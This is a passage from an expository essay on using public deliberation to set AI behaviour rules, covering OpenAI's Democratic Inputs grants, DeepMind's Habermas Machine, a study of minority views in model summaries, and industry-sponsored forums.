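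Discussion greatly changed opinions about tax revenue, which few people had thought about before, but only slightly changed opinions about the airport, a familiar local dispute. The study's design separates the effect of the event from that of the preparation, but not the effect of the small groups from that of the expert sessions.

Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer studied a citizens' jury on a disputed road through an Australian rainforest. They reported in 2003 that jurors changed their minds more while gathering information than in the formal discussion that followed. This was one small jury without a control group, and the jurors could already talk to one another while gathering information. Still, the result suggests that much of what people credit to deliberation may come from reading and listening.

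For the letter about the family house, a developer could randomly divide raters into three groups. The first would score the letter after reading the chat, the second after also reading a briefing on dementia and property transfers, and the third after reading both and discussing the letter. If the second and third groups gave similar scores, the developer could send everyone the briefing and skip the meetings. If their scores differed, showing the discussion's arguments to the second group would help the developer tell whether the arguments or social pressure had changed the third group's scores.

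### The teams that OpenAI funded

In 2023 OpenAI gave $100,000 each to ten teams under a programme called Democratic Inputs to AI. NED's *Leveraging AI for Democracy* (2024) places the grants in a wider effort to use language models to help large numbers of people deliberate. One of the teams developed the moral graph, and several others used discussion:

- Deliberation at Scale brought people together in small video calls with an AI facilitator.
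- vTaiwan, a Taiwanese participation project, and the British policy institute Chatham House adapted vTaiwan's combination of online voting and discussion to questions about AI.
- Rappler, a news organisation in the Philippines, linked discussions online and in person.
- Collective Dialogues had people respond in writing to questions and vote on one another's answers, then revised a draft policy with help from experts and the public.

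The Collective Dialogues team, led by Andrew Konya, came closest to producing finished rules. It wrote guidelines for how chatbots should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. The team reports that a run took two weeks, involved more than 1,500 Americans and cost about $10,000. In final votes, 75% to 81% of people supported the guidelines, and support was at least 70% in every demographic group the team examined, including both main political parties.

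The Anthropic and OpenAI projects had no such final vote, but Konya's team did not train a model on its guidelines to see how they worked in practice.

OpenAI reported in January 2024 that many of the ten teams found that public views changed often, sometimes from day to day. If so, a difference between surveys taken before and after a discussion may have little to do with the discussion, so a control group is essential. OpenAI then formed a team to build public input into its models, though its own 2025 study involved no discussion.

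### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried using a language model as the mediator. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues published their system in 2024 and named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher known for his work on public debate. It helps a small group, typically of five people, write a statement that its members can all accept:

1. Each person privately writes an opinion on a question.
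2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts many possible statements for the group.
3. Another model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, based on that person's opinion. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the drafts that the group will see.
4. People rank the selected statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system uses the criticisms to draft and select revised statements, and people vote again.

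The voting rule, the Schulze method, picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. The design pools preferences twice, first predicted ones and then real ones. Group members never talk to each other directly. In that respect the system resembles Delphi, with a language model as the organiser, though it produces a joint text.

The researchers tested the system with 5,734 people in Britain. In one experiment, a randomly chosen participant in each group also wrote statements. The others preferred the machine's version 56% of the time and rated its statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. This is a modest advantage over someone with no training in mediation, and a professional might have done better.

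People's views often moved closer together after the process. The researchers report that successful statements included dissenting views while still respecting the majority. They also report similar results in an online citizens' assembly with a representative British sample. As with human discussion, the convergence doesn't show that anyone's view improved. A fluent statement presented as the group's view may put pressure on a dissenter even if no one in the group does.

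For the letter, the machine might generate a statement that a chatbot may help if the mother understands the request and has her own solicitor. A rater could object that the chatbot can't check what she understands. The revised statement might then be that the chatbot should decline whenever the chat mentions dementia, and a developer could use this as a principle.

The process could also settle on the statement that chatbots should respect older people's interests, which everyone can accept while still disagreeing about the letter. The developer could check for this by asking the raters to apply the statement privately to several new letters. If they disagreed as much as before, the group would have agreed only on the wording.

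Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not check facts, keep people on the subject or moderate what they say. If four raters missed the message about dementia and the fifth misremembered it, the statement could repeat the mistake. When the work appeared, Melanie Garson, a specialist in conflict resolution at University College London, pointed out that participants have no chance to explain how they feel, and that doing so helps people develop empathy with those who disagree. She also warned that some minorities may be too small to influence a group's statement even if its consequences fall mostly on them.

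Revel and Pénigaud object mainly to certain uses of such tools. They argue that no collective will exists independently of the procedure that measures it, so the output should help people understand their disagreements, not serve as a binding decision. This is difficult for developers because training a model on a group's statement gives the statement practical force, even if it isn't binding in theory. Revel has worked at Meta since beginning the paper.

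### Whether model summaries drop minority views

Many deliberation projects use language models to summarise what people wrote. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests how well 18 models do this. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans on ten questions. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and then rated a summary on several qualities, including how well it represented their opinion. The researchers used those ratings to train a small model that could score many more summaries.

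To look more closely at minorities, they collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives, and asked people whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Summaries from all 18 models represented those who said yes less well than everyone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was as large as 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. For comparison, the overall scores of the best and worst models in the main test were only about 0.07 apart.

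People can be wrong about whether their view is unusual, so the researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content. Most of the models represented these less well too, by an average of 0.03 for tariffs and 0.04 for AI. Randomly chosen sets of the same size showed almost no gap. Fewer than 10% of the people in the two minority sets belonged to both. People who felt they were in a minority often wrote ordinary but hesitant answers, while people whose opinions had unusual content seldom realised it. One person in the second group thought tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race.

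The scoring model is a weak point. Its scores correlated with people's ratings at only about 0.48, although general-purpose language models did worse. It might also have been less accurate at detecting unusual opinions in a summary than common ones, which would exaggerate the gap.

The models in this test wrote each summary once, without feedback from the people whose views they summarised. The Habermas Machine's round of criticism lets a dissenter restore a missing point, but only if she notices the omission and bothers to write. A developer could ask each participant whether the summary includes their main reason, and publish the answers from people whose first judgments were in the minority. This would work better than asking only whether they approve, since someone may approve of a summary that leaves out an awkward objection.

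### Who controls company-sponsored deliberation

A careful discussion can still have little influence if the company that pays for it chooses the questions and is free to ignore the answers. Meta picked the countries for its 2023 forum. The proposals concerned how chatbots should treat users, and none dealt with who should make such decisions. Revel and Pénigaud note that people in any deliberative poll have to choose among options that someone else has set. If the chatbot writes the letter to the mother in every option, participants can't choose a refusal, even if the arguments are balanced and the groups are well run.

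Critics also worry about companies' motives. Democracy Technologies' *Open AI’s grant for deliberative processes* asks whether the public should be excited or worried that technology companies are using deliberation to help set their own industry's rules while governments consider regulation. OpenAI's call for grant applications described the projects as complementing regulation, not replacing it. A company could still use them to argue that regulation is less urgent.

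Calling a project "deliberative" can make it harder to judge what a company has done, because projects with that label range from weekend discussions to Collective Constitutional AI, in which participants did not talk to each other. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) examines projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned on the basis of deliberative democracy.

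Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, are more hopeful. They treat Meta's forums and Anthropic's experiment as first steps toward democratic control of AI and propose a scale for how much power an organisation has handed over. A company could move up such a scale by promising in advance either to adopt any proposal that passes a set threshold or to publish its reasons for refusing. Outsiders could then criticise the company more easily by comparing what it did with what it promised.

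The companies in the November 2025 forum have made no such commitment in their public statements about it. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the results "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", which suggests that the results confirmed existing plans. Meta calls public consultation a step toward understanding what people expect and hopes the forum will serve as a blueprint. Neither company describes training a model on the results.

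The forums' subjects may be part of the reason. Many proposals were about product features, such as whether users can delete their chat history or must approve a payment, which engineers can build without retraining a model. Others could be used directly in training. For example, Meta could turn the participants' preference for friendly companionship over romance into a principle for judging replies, and use the spread of their private second ratings to decide how firmly the model should apply it. To learn whether deliberation had improved the principle, Meta could write another version from the control group's ratings, train a second model on it and compare how the two models behave.
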